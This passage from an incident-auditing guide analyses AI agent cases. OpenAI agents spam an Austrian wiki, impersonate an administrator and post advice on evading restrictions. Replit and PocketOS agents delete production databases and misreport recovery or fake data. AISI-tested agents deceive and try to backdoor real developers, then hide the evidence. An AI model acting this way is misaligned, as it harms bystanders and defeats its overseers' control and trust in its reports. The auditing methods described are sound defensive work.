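| From 21 June, 13 addresses registered to OpenAI visited the pages, and the agents stopped the next day | OpenAI's staff knew of the activity and may have ended it | The visits do not show who stopped the agents |

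The first four rows would also fit an outside customer running OpenAI's models on Azure. The staff visits make that explanation much less likely, especially since the researchers found 42 more addresses with very similar browsing patterns. Together, the evidence justified saying "very probably OpenAI" on 4 September.

A day later, OpenAI wrote on X that "our agents wrote to several internet sites", as The Indian Express reported. An outsider can now treat OpenAI's responsibility for the wiki activity as established. But according to a dpa-AFX report, *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, OpenAI confirmed only that its agents were responsible and did not comment on details such as the agents' impersonation of an administrator. About 255 of the 17,000 edits came from outside Azure. OpenAI could check those against its own network records, and until it does, an auditor should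 list them as probable.

There is almost no public evidence about which model the agents used. The researchers believe that the agents on the wiki belonged to a different swarm from those that attacked Hugging Face. The Indian Express restated this as a claim that the underlying model appeared to be different, which does not follow, because two swarms can use the same model. One swarm can also use several models, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The number of agents is also uncertain, because the agents chose the 3,700 names themselves and one agent could have used two.

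Knowing which model the agents used would help to explain how so many of them found the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have rewarded agents for using it, so that later agents already knew where to look. If so, deleting the pages and blocking the site would leave the habit in the model, and the agents might look for a similar site. If each agent instead found the wiki through a search, blocking such sites would be more effective. OpenAI could check its training records, but an outsider can only report the question as open.

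### What OpenAI knew, and how it classed the case

Seetharaman and Satter report that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", while the visits in the server log began eleven weeks before the story. Both may be right, since the staff who looked at the pages in June may not have told the officials. The log shows that someone at OpenAI opened the pages, but an auditor would need internal messages and interviews to find out what they understood and whom they told.

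Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of such activity and met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI said claims that its legal team had discouraged investigation were false. Mowshowitz considers OpenAI's silence a cover-up, partly because its reply to a congressional letter on 31 August did not disclose the wiki activity. Willison finds a cover-up hard to understand because the evidence was on public websites. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that OpenAI knew about the activity and did not disclose it until others had, but it doesn't establish why.

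OpenAI's explanation is that it had classed the case as misalignment, meaning unintended behaviour by a model, and had treated it as a research matter. SiliconANGLE reports that the Hugging Face breach instead went through a conventional incident response. The distinction has some basis, because nobody has reported that the agents took private data from the wiki, and TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* describes similar activity on more than ten other sites as closer to spam than to hacking.

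But the classification started from what the behaviour revealed about the model and gave too little weight to its effect on somebody else's website. A company could avoid this by always starting an incident response when an agent makes an unauthorised change to a system the company doesn't own, however minor the change looks. OpenAI has since said that its disclosure practices need to expand and that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026).

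### Listing the places and collecting the records

On 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI asking for a list of every website and channel its agents had used to coordinate and get around its restrictions. A write check also begins with such a list, but the auditor's version should include every place that accepts changes, whether or not the agents used it to coordinate.

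The first public list missed 12 websites that researchers found within days. Fortune (2026) reported that the new findings pointed to activity both before and after the period in the original report. Some of the added sites were university link shorteners, which turn a long web address into a short one. They are easy to overlook, but agents can write to them because they save a record each time someone creates a link. The independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack could not have completed the list, because Wijk and colleagues examined events from 26 June onwards, after nearly all of the wiki activity.

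The researchers had found DseWiki by asking an AI model, Kimi K3, which categories of software might accept changes through GET requests, and then checking examples of each. An auditor can use the same method, but one working for the operator should start with the network log, which ought to show every address the agent contacted. For each address, the auditor checks whether a visitor can change anything there, including by registering an account. According to the dpa-AFX report, agents on DseWiki registered an account under a name almost identical to an administrator's. Such an account remains usable after someone has deleted every page written from it.

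The auditor then collects the operator's logs, which show what the agent sent and perhaps why, and the receiving site's history, which shows what changed. The Nightingale researchers had only the site's records, so they could count the edits but had to guess at the agents' motives. OpenAI has the agents' reasoning text, but it would still need DseWiki's history to learn which requests succeeded and which pages remained.

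A large organisation can search its own records, as the Wikimedia Foundation did. It found that agents had edited its wikis, almost always in practice areas that general readers don't see, and had tried and failed to compromise a public note-taking tool. It found no evidence that agents had compromised its systems or used them to coordinate. The foundation also complained that attributing the activity was difficult and took a lot of effort, and it qualified most of its findings with the word "believe". A volunteer who runs a small wiki could hardly do the same work. The operator should therefore give each affected site the times and network addresses of its agents' visits, so that the owner can search for them.

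### Authorised, unauthorised or unknown

An agent needs permission for a change from both the company that runs it and the owner of whatever it is changing. DseWiki let anyone edit, but OpenAI's task did not allow writing. Wikipedia also accepts edits from the public, but bots must be disclosed and approved by the community. The foundation found that nobody had sought approval for these edits, so they would have been unauthorised even if the operator had permitted them.

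For the shop's refund agent, part of the list might look like this:

| Change | Record from the receiving side | Did the shop allow it? | Did the other party allow it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30 refund for a broken kettle | Payment provider's log | Yes | Yes | Authorised |
| Collection booked by opening a link | Courier's booking record | No, the agent could only read links | Yes | Unauthorised |
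| Question posted on a supplier's forum | Forum's edit history | Yes | No, the forum bans unapproved bots | Unauthorised |
| Customer's delivery address changed | Order system's change history | No request from the customer on file | Yes, the system accepted it | Unknown |

The unknown items deserve the most attention, because the auditor always faces some pressure to count them as authorised once nobody has complained. The auditor should ask the customer about the delivery address, and if the customer doesn't answer, the item stays unknown in the final report.

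Failed attempts belong on the list too, with a note that nothing changed. A few of the edits Wikimedia found altered the settings of a citation tool, and the foundation believes the agents meant to use it to fetch data from other sites. On DseWiki, agents tried to tamper with the site itself. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that this amounted to a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disputed the description. An auditor can leave that dispute open and describe what the agent tried to change, whether it succeeded, and what the change would have allowed.

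### Removing what the agents left

DseWiki had received 20 edits in the previous ten years when its moderator noticed the spam on 2 June. According to Business Today (2026), the moderator deleted pages one by one every evening for six weeks, which took tens of hours in total. The agents wrote new pages faster than the moderator could delete them. On 19 June, one agent noticed the order in which the pages were disappearing and made a backup that would last longer.

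The moderator could not stop the agents and had no easy way to find out who ran them. OpenAI could have stopped them, but the first visits that the researchers attribute to its staff came on 21 June, almost three weeks after the moderator began deleting pages. The moderator could have been spared most of that work only if OpenAI had noticed the activity earlier. Cleaning up before the agents stop is largely wasted effort, which is another reason to check runtime presence first.

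Once the agents have stopped, the site's owner should decide what to reverse. The operator can supply a full list of changes and offer to do the work or pay for it, but it should not send another agent to edit the site without the owner's consent. An owner may prefer to restore last month's backup, or to keep some of the pages as a record of what happened.

Finding the owner can take some care. Reuters called DseWiki a German website, and other outlets repeated it, but Cornelißen points out that the wiki is not in Germany. Wiener Zeitung's *Angriff auf österreichische Website* reports that the Austrian developer Helmut Leitner runs it and has put a notice about the agents' activity on its front page. Krone's *Warum KI-Agenten Website aus Graz kapern wollten* reports that Leitner, who is based in Graz, said in a radio interview that the swarm had used several of his open wikis. An operator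 that cleaned up only the best-known one would leave material on the others.

Before anyone deletes anything, the auditor should save each page with its edit history and the server log for the same dates. A copy of the page alone would not include the times and addresses that link an edit to an agent. The moderator did not do this in June, since the pages looked like ordinary spam. The researchers could rebuild most of the deleted pages only because the wiki had kept their edit history.

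The saved copy also needs protection. The agents' pages contained advice on getting around restrictions, and any agent that can read them may act on that advice, much as the benefits agent acted on a false entry in its memory. The Nightingale researchers removed personal information from their copy and put it online so that others could check their work. This was reasonable because the company had said nothing, but it means the agents' messages are still on the open web after the moderator's clean-up. An auditor working for the operator has less reason to publish and should keep the full copy where agents cannot reach it, record its cryptographic hash and give the owner access.

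## The Replit database deletion: rules stated but not enforced

OpenAI's agents could write to DseWiki even though their task only allowed reading. An earlier, simpler case had the same gap between a rule and its enforcement. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live production database after he had told it to make no more changes. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not recover the data.

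### What happened at Replit

Replit's customers describe the software they want in ordinary language, and an agent writes and runs it. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using Replit to build an application around a database of executives and companies. He had declared a "code and action freeze", a period in which nothing in the live system should change. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the data during the freeze and afterwards described this as "a catastrophic failure on my part". In a post of 18 July, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), Lemkin dated the deletion to the previous day.

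The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore databases and that it had destroyed every version. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback as covering database changes.

Lemkin accused the agent of lying. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave a more ordinary explanation, that the agent had no access to the right internal documentation. That could explain the false claim about rollback, but not Lemkin's other complaints that the agent had covered up faults with fake data and reports, and had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

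Lemkin also said that he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS" not to do something. In The Register's account, this remark follows the passage about fictional people, so it is poor evidence that he told the agent eleven times to leave the database alone. An auditor should match each instruction to the action it forbade.

Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. It was possible because Replit applications used a single database for development and live data, according to a Replit announcement excerpted by PulseAugur. The agent was therefore building and testing on the live application's records. On 20 July, Lemkin concluded that customers had no way to enforce a freeze, and said the agent had broken another freeze seconds after he posted this.

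### The PocketOS deletion in April 2026

The best-documented comparable case from 2026 is the deletion of a production database at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, because both PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, published detailed accounts. PocketOS's founder wrote the first a day after the deletion (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). On Friday 24 April, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway storage volume, which held the production database. The agent used an access token from a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains.

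On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Railway published.

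Replit's agent had direct access to live data. The PocketOS agent was supposed to work on a test copy and reached production only because the token allowed it to. An audit that checked only where the agent was meant to work would have found a problem at Replit and missed the one at PocketOS.

### Instruction, permission and control

An auditor has to distinguish between instructions, permissions and controls, though people tend to call them all "rules". An instruction is a written request that the agent do or avoid something. A permission is an action that a system lets the agent's account take. A control is a mechanism that stops an action the account could otherwise take, delays it, or holds it for approval.

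| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 | Evidence that it existed at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A freeze, and an order to make no changes without permission | Orders not to guess and not to run destructive git commands unasked | The text the model received before the action, with the time |
| Permission | The agent could change the live database | The token could delete production volumes | The account and token settings on that date, or the success of the action |
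| Control | Lemkin found none that enforced the freeze | A 48-hour delay on deletions made in Railway's dashboard, but not on those made by programs | The configuration and its change history, a record of actions it stopped, or a test by the same route |

If an agent quotes a rule after an incident, the rule was in its input when it wrote the explanation. The rule may not have been there when the agent acted, because someone may have added it in between or the software may have shortened the earlier conversation. To check, the auditor needs the model's input from just before the action. The version history also helps if standing rules are kept in a file.

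The wording of the rules also matters. The PocketOS agent quoted a rule against destructive git commands (git tracks versions of code) and admitted to breaking every principle it had been given. But deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the agent did not break that rule as written. The order not to guess fits better, but it is too vague for two auditors to apply consistently. The finding should be that the written rules did not clearly forbid deleting production data, a weakness the company can fix. In other incidents, nobody stated the relevant rule at all.

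Permissions are usually easier to establish. Railway's system accepted the token and carried out the deletion, so the token allowed deletion, whatever Crane intended when he created it. He and Railway disagree about whether he could have created a more limited one. Crane wrote that Railway did not let customers limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab describes four levels of access and says this token had the broadest, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. An auditor could settle the disagreement with a dated copy of the token page, but can explain how the deletion was possible without settling it.

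Auditors are most likely to accept weak evidence when they check controls. Crane quotes Cursor documentation describing guardrails that can stop destructive actions. A product page is evidence that a company offered a feature, but not that a particular customer had switched it on or that it worked. Railway's delay worked only for deletions made through the dashboard. An auditor who tested it there would have concluded that it worked, although the agent had used a different route.

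Human approval can also fail as a control. Alexey's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes another 2026 case, in which the owner of an online course platform let an agent remove what he took to be newly created duplicates. The agent had replaced the file listing his infrastructure with an older one, and its removal command destroyed the whole production system. He could have stopped the command, but he did not know what it would delete. When a log shows that someone approved an action, the auditor should find out what that person saw at the time.

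Crane wrote that two safeguards, Cursor's system prompt and his own project rules, failed at once. Both were written instructions rather than enforced controls. He reaches much the same conclusion and argues that enforcement has to be in the systems that carry out the action. Engineers already preferred to enforce rules in software before AI agents were common. After an incident, Netlify (2017) required a second senior engineer to approve any custom change to live data, but said that software safeguards should come first where possible.

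### Replaying the log against a written rule

To test compliance, the auditor takes the log of what the agent did and applies the rule to each line. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, provide a useful way to write such rules. They observe that many violations depend on a sequence of steps. An agent may be allowed to read a customer database and allowed to send email, but reading the database and then emailing someone outside the company could be a leak. They call the sequence of steps a path, and define a policy as a function of four inputs:

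π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent's identity, P is the path so far, s\* is the action the agent is about to take, and Σ is the state of the organisation, such as whether a freeze is in force. The result is the probability that the action would break the policy, which is 0 or 1 for most practical rules.

A prompt makes a bad action less likely but doesn't check whether the agent is about to take one, so in these terms it is not a policy. Ordinary access control is a policy, but it depends only on the agent's identity and the type of action. It can block an agent from sending any email, but it can't block email only after the agent has read confidential data.

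Suppose the online shop also uses a coding agent, and freezes its systems for a sale from 18:00 on Friday 6 March to 08:00 on Monday 9 March. The rule is that the agent makes no production writes between the start and end of the freeze. Before opening the log, the auditor defines a write as any action that adds, changes or deletes data or its structure, and takes the time from the database's own clock. The rule then becomes:

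violation = 1 if the action is a write, the target is production, and start ≤ time < end
violation = 0 otherwise

| Line | Time on Friday | Action | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17:58 | Changes 40 prices | Production | 0: the freeze had not started |
| 2 | 18:20 | Reads the list of orders | Production | 0: reading is not a write |
| 3 | 18:31 | Deletes test customers | Development | 0: the target is not production |
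| 4 | 18:40 | Runs a script it wrote | Production | Unknown: the log does not show what the script did |
| 5 | 18:47 | Deletes the customer table | Production | 1: violation |

Lines 1 and 5 are both production writes by the same agent. A fixed write permission would allow both or block both, because it doesn't change when the freeze starts. The shop could easily have enforced the freeze by withdrawing the agent's write permission at 18:00 and restoring it on Monday.

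Line 3 depends on whether the label "development" is accurate. If both names lead to the same database, as they would have in Replit's old setup, line 3 is also a violation. The auditor should check which address the connection used. The auditor can't judge line 4 before checking the database's own log, which should show any changes the script made. That log is also the better source for the other lines, since an agent may have falsified its transcript, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

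The path matters once the rule has an exception. Suppose the agent may write during the freeze if a manager approved that change earlier in the same run. Line 5 is then a violation only if no such approval appears before it. An approval at 18:50 or for a different change doesn't count.

The auditor should replay the whole log, including the days before the damage. Lemkin wrote in a post on 18 July that the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes". If the logs confirm this, a daily replay would have flagged the breaches before the deletion, while they were still minor.

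Kaptein and colleagues want policies to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same result and another auditor can reproduce it. This requires a record of the organisation's state at each step and the policy version in force at the time. A calendar entry for the shop's freeze is not enough if someone moved the start time that afternoon.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Two of its three authors, Kaptein and Khan, are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing software of this kind. Kaptein and colleagues intend such software mainly to check actions before they happen, and they acknowledge that an agent able to write and run its own code might take actions the software can't detect. Replaying a log is the weaker version because it can find a violation but not prevent one, though this doesn't matter for an auditor, who arrives after the incident.

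### Why an agent's explanation is a lead

After both deletions, the agent produced what looked like a confession. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent said yes and repeated most of his wording. An answer like that contains little information that wasn't already in the question. An investigator should ask what happened between two stated times, without suggesting an answer.

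A model writes an explanation of its actions the same way it writes other text, from whatever the conversation contains. It has no separate record of how it chose them. It may also be wrong about the systems around it, as the agent was about rollback. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account.

People came to accept some of the agent's claims as fact. News reports said the deletion affected records for about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies, which matches a message from the agent that gave 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The figures may be right, but an auditor would count the records in a backup before using them.

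An agent's account of an incident can direct an investigator to the right records. Alvim (2026), in *Bad Vibes*, argues that an agent can no more confess than a beetle walking across a keyboard can, and accuses Crane of blaming software for his own decisions. The objection to the word "confess" is fair, but the comparison goes too far. In September 2026, a developer had good reason to heed a coding agent that told him to stop and read because it had broken something. It had deleted about 48,000 of his original files after being told to leave them alone (TechRadar's *'I broke something'*).

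The auditor should therefore turn each claim into something a record can confirm or contradict. Replit's agent said that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. The auditor can't verify panic, but the query log would show whether queries returned nothing shortly before the deletion. The PocketOS agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The auditor can check whether the agent looked up which environment the volume belonged to. If it did and the result was production, the explanation is false. If the log contains no such lookup, the explanation is still plausible but unproven.

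### What changed afterwards

Within days of the deletion, Replit began separating development and production databases. The change was still in beta when Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described it. SaaStr, Lemkin's site, reported that the new system restricts the agent to development databases by default. This addresses the cause directly by replacing an instruction with a limit on access. Replit also introduced a planning mode in which the agent discusses work without changing code.

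An auditor still has to check that the separation applies to the application under review. Replit's documentation warns that an application may use another database if its owner has connected one, and suggests asking the agent which database the code reads. That is a reasonable shortcut for a customer, but an auditor should read the code and then make a harmless change in development to see whether it appears in the live application.

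Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs and now delays the deletion of backups too. When Abdelwahab wrote, it was still reviewing how it presents token permissions. The delay is a good control because it works whatever the agent's reason for deleting something. But someone has to notice the deletion within 48 hours, which may not happen with a rarely used database over a long weekend. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* noted that Cursor and Anthropic had made no comparable statements.

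Another approach is to remove the dangerous command. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, reports that Prisma, a database software company, removed the reset command from version 8 of its product. This is Prisma's account of its own product. An agent with a database password that grants enough access could still delete data by other means, so the auditor should check which version is installed and what else the agent's credentials allow.

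### Checking the recovery

Before restoring anything, the auditor saves the damaged system and its logs. According to the Replit guide quoted by The Stack, a rollback also discards the conversation with the agent, so a customer who rolls back first may lose the instructions and the agent's replies.

The auditor then restores the latest backup from before the damage to a separate copy, and notes the backup's time and how long the restoration took. The auditor should also open some of the restored records and run the application on the copy, because a message that the restoration succeeded is not enough. In the September case, git could still list thousands of the deleted files by name but could not recover their contents.

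Next, the auditor compares record counts with figures the agent could not have changed. Suppose the shop's last backup was at 02:00 on Friday, a separate monitoring service counted the records at 18:45, and the deletion happened at 18:47. The payment provider can supply some of the missing data.

| Records | Count at 18:45 | In the 02:00 backup | Missing | Found at the payment provider | Still missing |
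|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 12,480 | 12,431 | 49 | 41 | 8 |
| Orders | 58,212 | 57,996 | 216 | 203 | 13 |
| Staff notes | 9,105 | 9,067 | 38 | 0 | 38 |

The shop is missing 303 records and can rebuild all but 59 of them. Even the 244 rebuilt orders may be incomplete, because a payment record has the amount and date but probably not the customer's request to leave the parcel with a neighbour. The auditor should list the rebuilt orders as partly recovered.

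Matching record counts can also mislead, because the total stays the same if an agent deletes 200 real customer records and invents 200 others. Replit's agent did fill a database with fictional people. Comparing record IDs will catch such a swap, and checking a random sample against the payment provider's records will catch invented details.

Changes made between the last backup and the deletion are usually the hardest to recover. After an older outage unrelated to AI, GitHub's *Today’s Outage* warned that changes from that period might be gone. GitHub's engineers had also left one large table out of the first restoration to save time. If the company being audited postpones restoring any data, the auditor should record what was left out and check later that someone restored it. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that when Claude Opus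 5 mistook a production database for a test one in July 2026, backups saved only part of the data.

But people can also give up on recovery too early. Lemkin's agent wrongly told him that recovery was impossible. Railway's dashboard made PocketOS's backups look unavailable, but Railway held separate backups for disasters such as the loss of a data centre. Crane did not know about these when he wrote that three months of bookings had gone. The auditor should ask the hosting company what copies it keeps before calling anything lost, and should date the conclusion: "Not recovered by 12 March from the 02:00 backup, the payment provider's records or the hosting company's own copies."

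## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests: rules that were never stated

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, tried to deceive and attack people who had nothing to do with the test. Their instructions did not prohibit this, whereas Lemkin had told Replit's agent to change nothing. AISI disclosed the case on 4 August. The main figures are in its *Incident Report*, a blog post that accompanied a 35-page technical report.

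### The test and its most serious run

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for practising attacks. In each run, an agent had to get into the network and find a hidden piece of text. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but the agents could use the open internet. AISI had also switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber requests.

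AISI made both choices deliberately, to measure what a capable attacker could do with these models. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) contrasts AISI's tests with those at other laboratories, where agents got online through a flaw or a misconfiguration.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and one run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced the other two.

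The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. A Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for anything related to the exercise and found an open-source project whose name happened to match a keyword. This led it to a second developer, who also had no connection to AISI. The agent planned to plant malicious code in one developer's software, wrongly believing that a machine in the simulated network would install it. It submitted the code, invented people to vouch for it, and wrote to both developers under false identities. A bystander publicly warned that the code was malicious. The agent denied this and tried to hide the evidence, but the maintainer rejected the change, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

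AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but outsiders were affected. A member of the public tested the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment, according to a diagram from the technical report described by Willison (2026). The maintainer also faced a pressure campaign. An auditor should list such effects even when the attack fails.

### The response

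On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. They declared an incident, stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders had taken more than five hours to begin stopping runs.

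But the unsanctioned activity had gone on for up to three days before the alert. The alert was about how the agent connected to the internet, so an agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer. AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for the evaluation.

The one-hour figure also applies only to AISI's own machines. The agents had left accounts, messages and hidden instructions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. One agent left account details and directions for other agents, and later agents found and used them. AISI worked with GitHub to remove this material and notify the users involved, and contacted other affected parties itself. An audit should therefore give one time for the end of the runs and another for the removal of the last item left on outside systems.

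AISI then searched all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that the runs contained more than 212,000 messages. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts. AISI's highest-risk cyber tests stayed paused until the end of September. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that AISI had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations, and that most testing could resume.

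### The contributing factors

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including the disabled safeguards, the internet access and the lack of explicit prohibitions. The blog post groups the causes differently and adds the difficulty of the task, the agent's persistence and the lack of suitable monitoring. The last column of the table suggests how an auditor could find out how much each factor mattered.

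| Factor | AISI's account | A check on its importance |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | AISI disabled the filters to measure the models' full ability | Repeat the task in simulation with the filters on |
| Internet access | Agents needed it to download tools, but AISI did not limit it to that | See whether the task works with access only to the tool sites |
| No explicit prohibition | AISI had not thought one necessary for models with alignment training | Repeat the task with the prohibition added |
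| Hard or misconfigured task | Some prompts led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the intended scope | Compare runs with faulty and correct prompts |
| Persistence | The agent kept looking for a way through, including by deceiving people | Compare several models on the same task |
| Monitoring | General security monitoring noticed the activity afterwards | Play the saved traffic through the new monitor |

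The faulty prompts are the factor most likely to be underestimated, given how the agents in the Hugging Face attack responded to impossible tasks. AISI argues that the prompts don't fully explain the conduct, since in some runs the agent behaved the same way even when it had all the instructions it needed. That is a good argument, but "some runs" doesn't show how much the prompts contributed. An auditor should sort all 122 runs by whether the prompt was faulty and report the share of runs with unsanctioned actions in each group.

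### What the instructions covered

The agents did have a written scope. AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), reproduces an edited version of the notes that the agent in the most serious run was working from. The notes name three target networks and put the agent's own network, a support network and one server off limits, but they don't mention the rest of the internet.

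Such an exclusion list is weak evidence of permission to attack everything else, because nobody writing one would think to name an unrelated programmer. Professional security testers normally treat everything outside the named targets as forbidden.

GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions also violated its terms of service, which are written rules, though not AISI's. OpenAI's agents had similarly broken a written rule on Wikipedia.

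### When conduct breaches an implied limit

If no written rule covers an action, the auditor has to write out the limit that they believe applied and show what it rests on. The basis should have existed before the incident. Otherwise, the auditor may invent a rule to fit the damage. Four bases are useful:

- The stated targets. An action against anyone else needs some other justification.
- The purpose of a permission. AISI granted internet access so that agents could download tools, which doesn't extend to writing to strangers under false names.
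- The rights of other people, including a website's terms and the law.
- The judgement of informed readers who see what the agent saw but don't know what happened next.

The last of these is the easiest to test. Järviniemi and colleagues gave several models the agent's notes and asked whether attacking the maintainer was in scope. Most of the models consistently answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Mythos 5 needed about four added clarifications before it answered correctly more than half the time.

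However, the models did not see exactly what the agent had seen. When a conversation grows too long for a model, the software replaces it with a summary, a process called compaction. The agent's original summary described real people as "personas", which presented a guess as fact, and the agent then read it as background. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced such words with neutral ones. An auditor judging what the agent could reasonably have concluded should show readers the original version as well. The word "persona" is also an example of the memory problem described earlier, though no outsider was involved here.

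Suppose the online shop's refund agent has to recover the cost of broken kettles from the courier, and it writes to the courier posing as the customer. Its instructions don't mention impersonation, but the shop gave it an email account to write on the shop's behalf, so posing as the customer breaches an implied limit. If the agent instead sends the courier five polite reminders in one day, the auditor has no good basis for calling that a breach and should report a gap in the instructions.

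### Fault in the set-up and in the conduct

Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when AISI had given them internet access and removed the filters. AISI accepts that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both stressed that the test conditions did not reflect normal use. They are right, though both have an interest in emphasising it. The exercise was also a simulation, in which an agent could expect to meet fictional people.

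But the agent had evidence that the developers were real. In reasoning quoted by iTnews, it wrote, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." It still treated them as part of the exercise. AISI described the evidence as mixed and could not establish how far the agent understood that it was acting against real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether clearer information would have stopped the attack. They restarted the run in a simulation from just before the agent submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 clarifications to its notes, including one that the maintainers were not authorised targets. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the notes also contained a direct order not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

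This result supports both sides. The order stopped most of the attacks, so the missing prohibition probably mattered a lot. But the agent had ignored a plain statement of scope, and 3 failures in 25 are far too many for a rule that protects strangers. The agent might fail less often if the order were in the system prompt, where an operator would normally put it.

The model's answers to direct questions also suggest that missing information doesn't fully explain its behavior. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was simulated more often as the attack went on, without evidence to justify the change. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting that conclusion. They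 call this "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may reward conclusions that let a model finish its task, but acknowledge that their evidence for that cause is indirect.

The audit therefore needs separate findings on the test set-up and the agent's conduct, as in the Hugging Face case. Deceiving the maintainer was out of bounds on all four bases, whatever AISI had left out of the instructions. The fix for the set-up can't depend on improving the model. AISI (2026) likewise wrote in October that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

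Some of the milder actions are harder to judge. In the GPT-5.6 Sol run and four Mythos 5 runs, the agents made attack tools on the test machine reachable from the internet, according to iTnews. In a hacking exercise with open internet access, an agent could reasonably think this was allowed. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent also registered accounts with six outside providers and got past checks meant to keep out automated sign-ups. That probably broke the providers' terms, which the auditor should look up before writing the finding.

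### How AISI defined an unsanctioned action

AISI counted 19 "distinct actions beyond the scope of the testing parameters" and assessed each for its potential to cause real-world harm. Its blog post describes all 19 as targeting real people and organisations. The technical report, in a passage quoted by Willison, describes 19 instances "including" cases that targeted them. The report's wording is more accurate, because making a tool reachable from the internet doesn't target anyone in particular.

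The word "distinct" can also be read in more than one way. In the most serious run, the agent sent five file transfers to the two developers, which could reasonably count as five actions, as two (one for each recipient) or as part of a single campaign. An auditor should write the counting rule first, have two people apply it separately to the same transcripts, and report where they disagreed.

The definition should also separate scope from severity. Registering an account and sending malicious code to a stranger may both be out of scope, but a single total would count them equally. For the shop, the auditor could mark each action as having no outside effect, a reversible effect or a lasting one, and report how many fall into each group.

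### Runs, actions and models

AISI warned that the 19 actions were not separate incidents, since most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The Hacker News adds that the figures of 17 for Mythos 5 and 2 for GPT-5.6 Sol are counts, not rates. Rates can be calculated from the blog post, which reports 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5's actions came from nine runs, and both of GPT-5.6 Sol's came from one.

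| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate | 95 per cent interval | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% | 19 |

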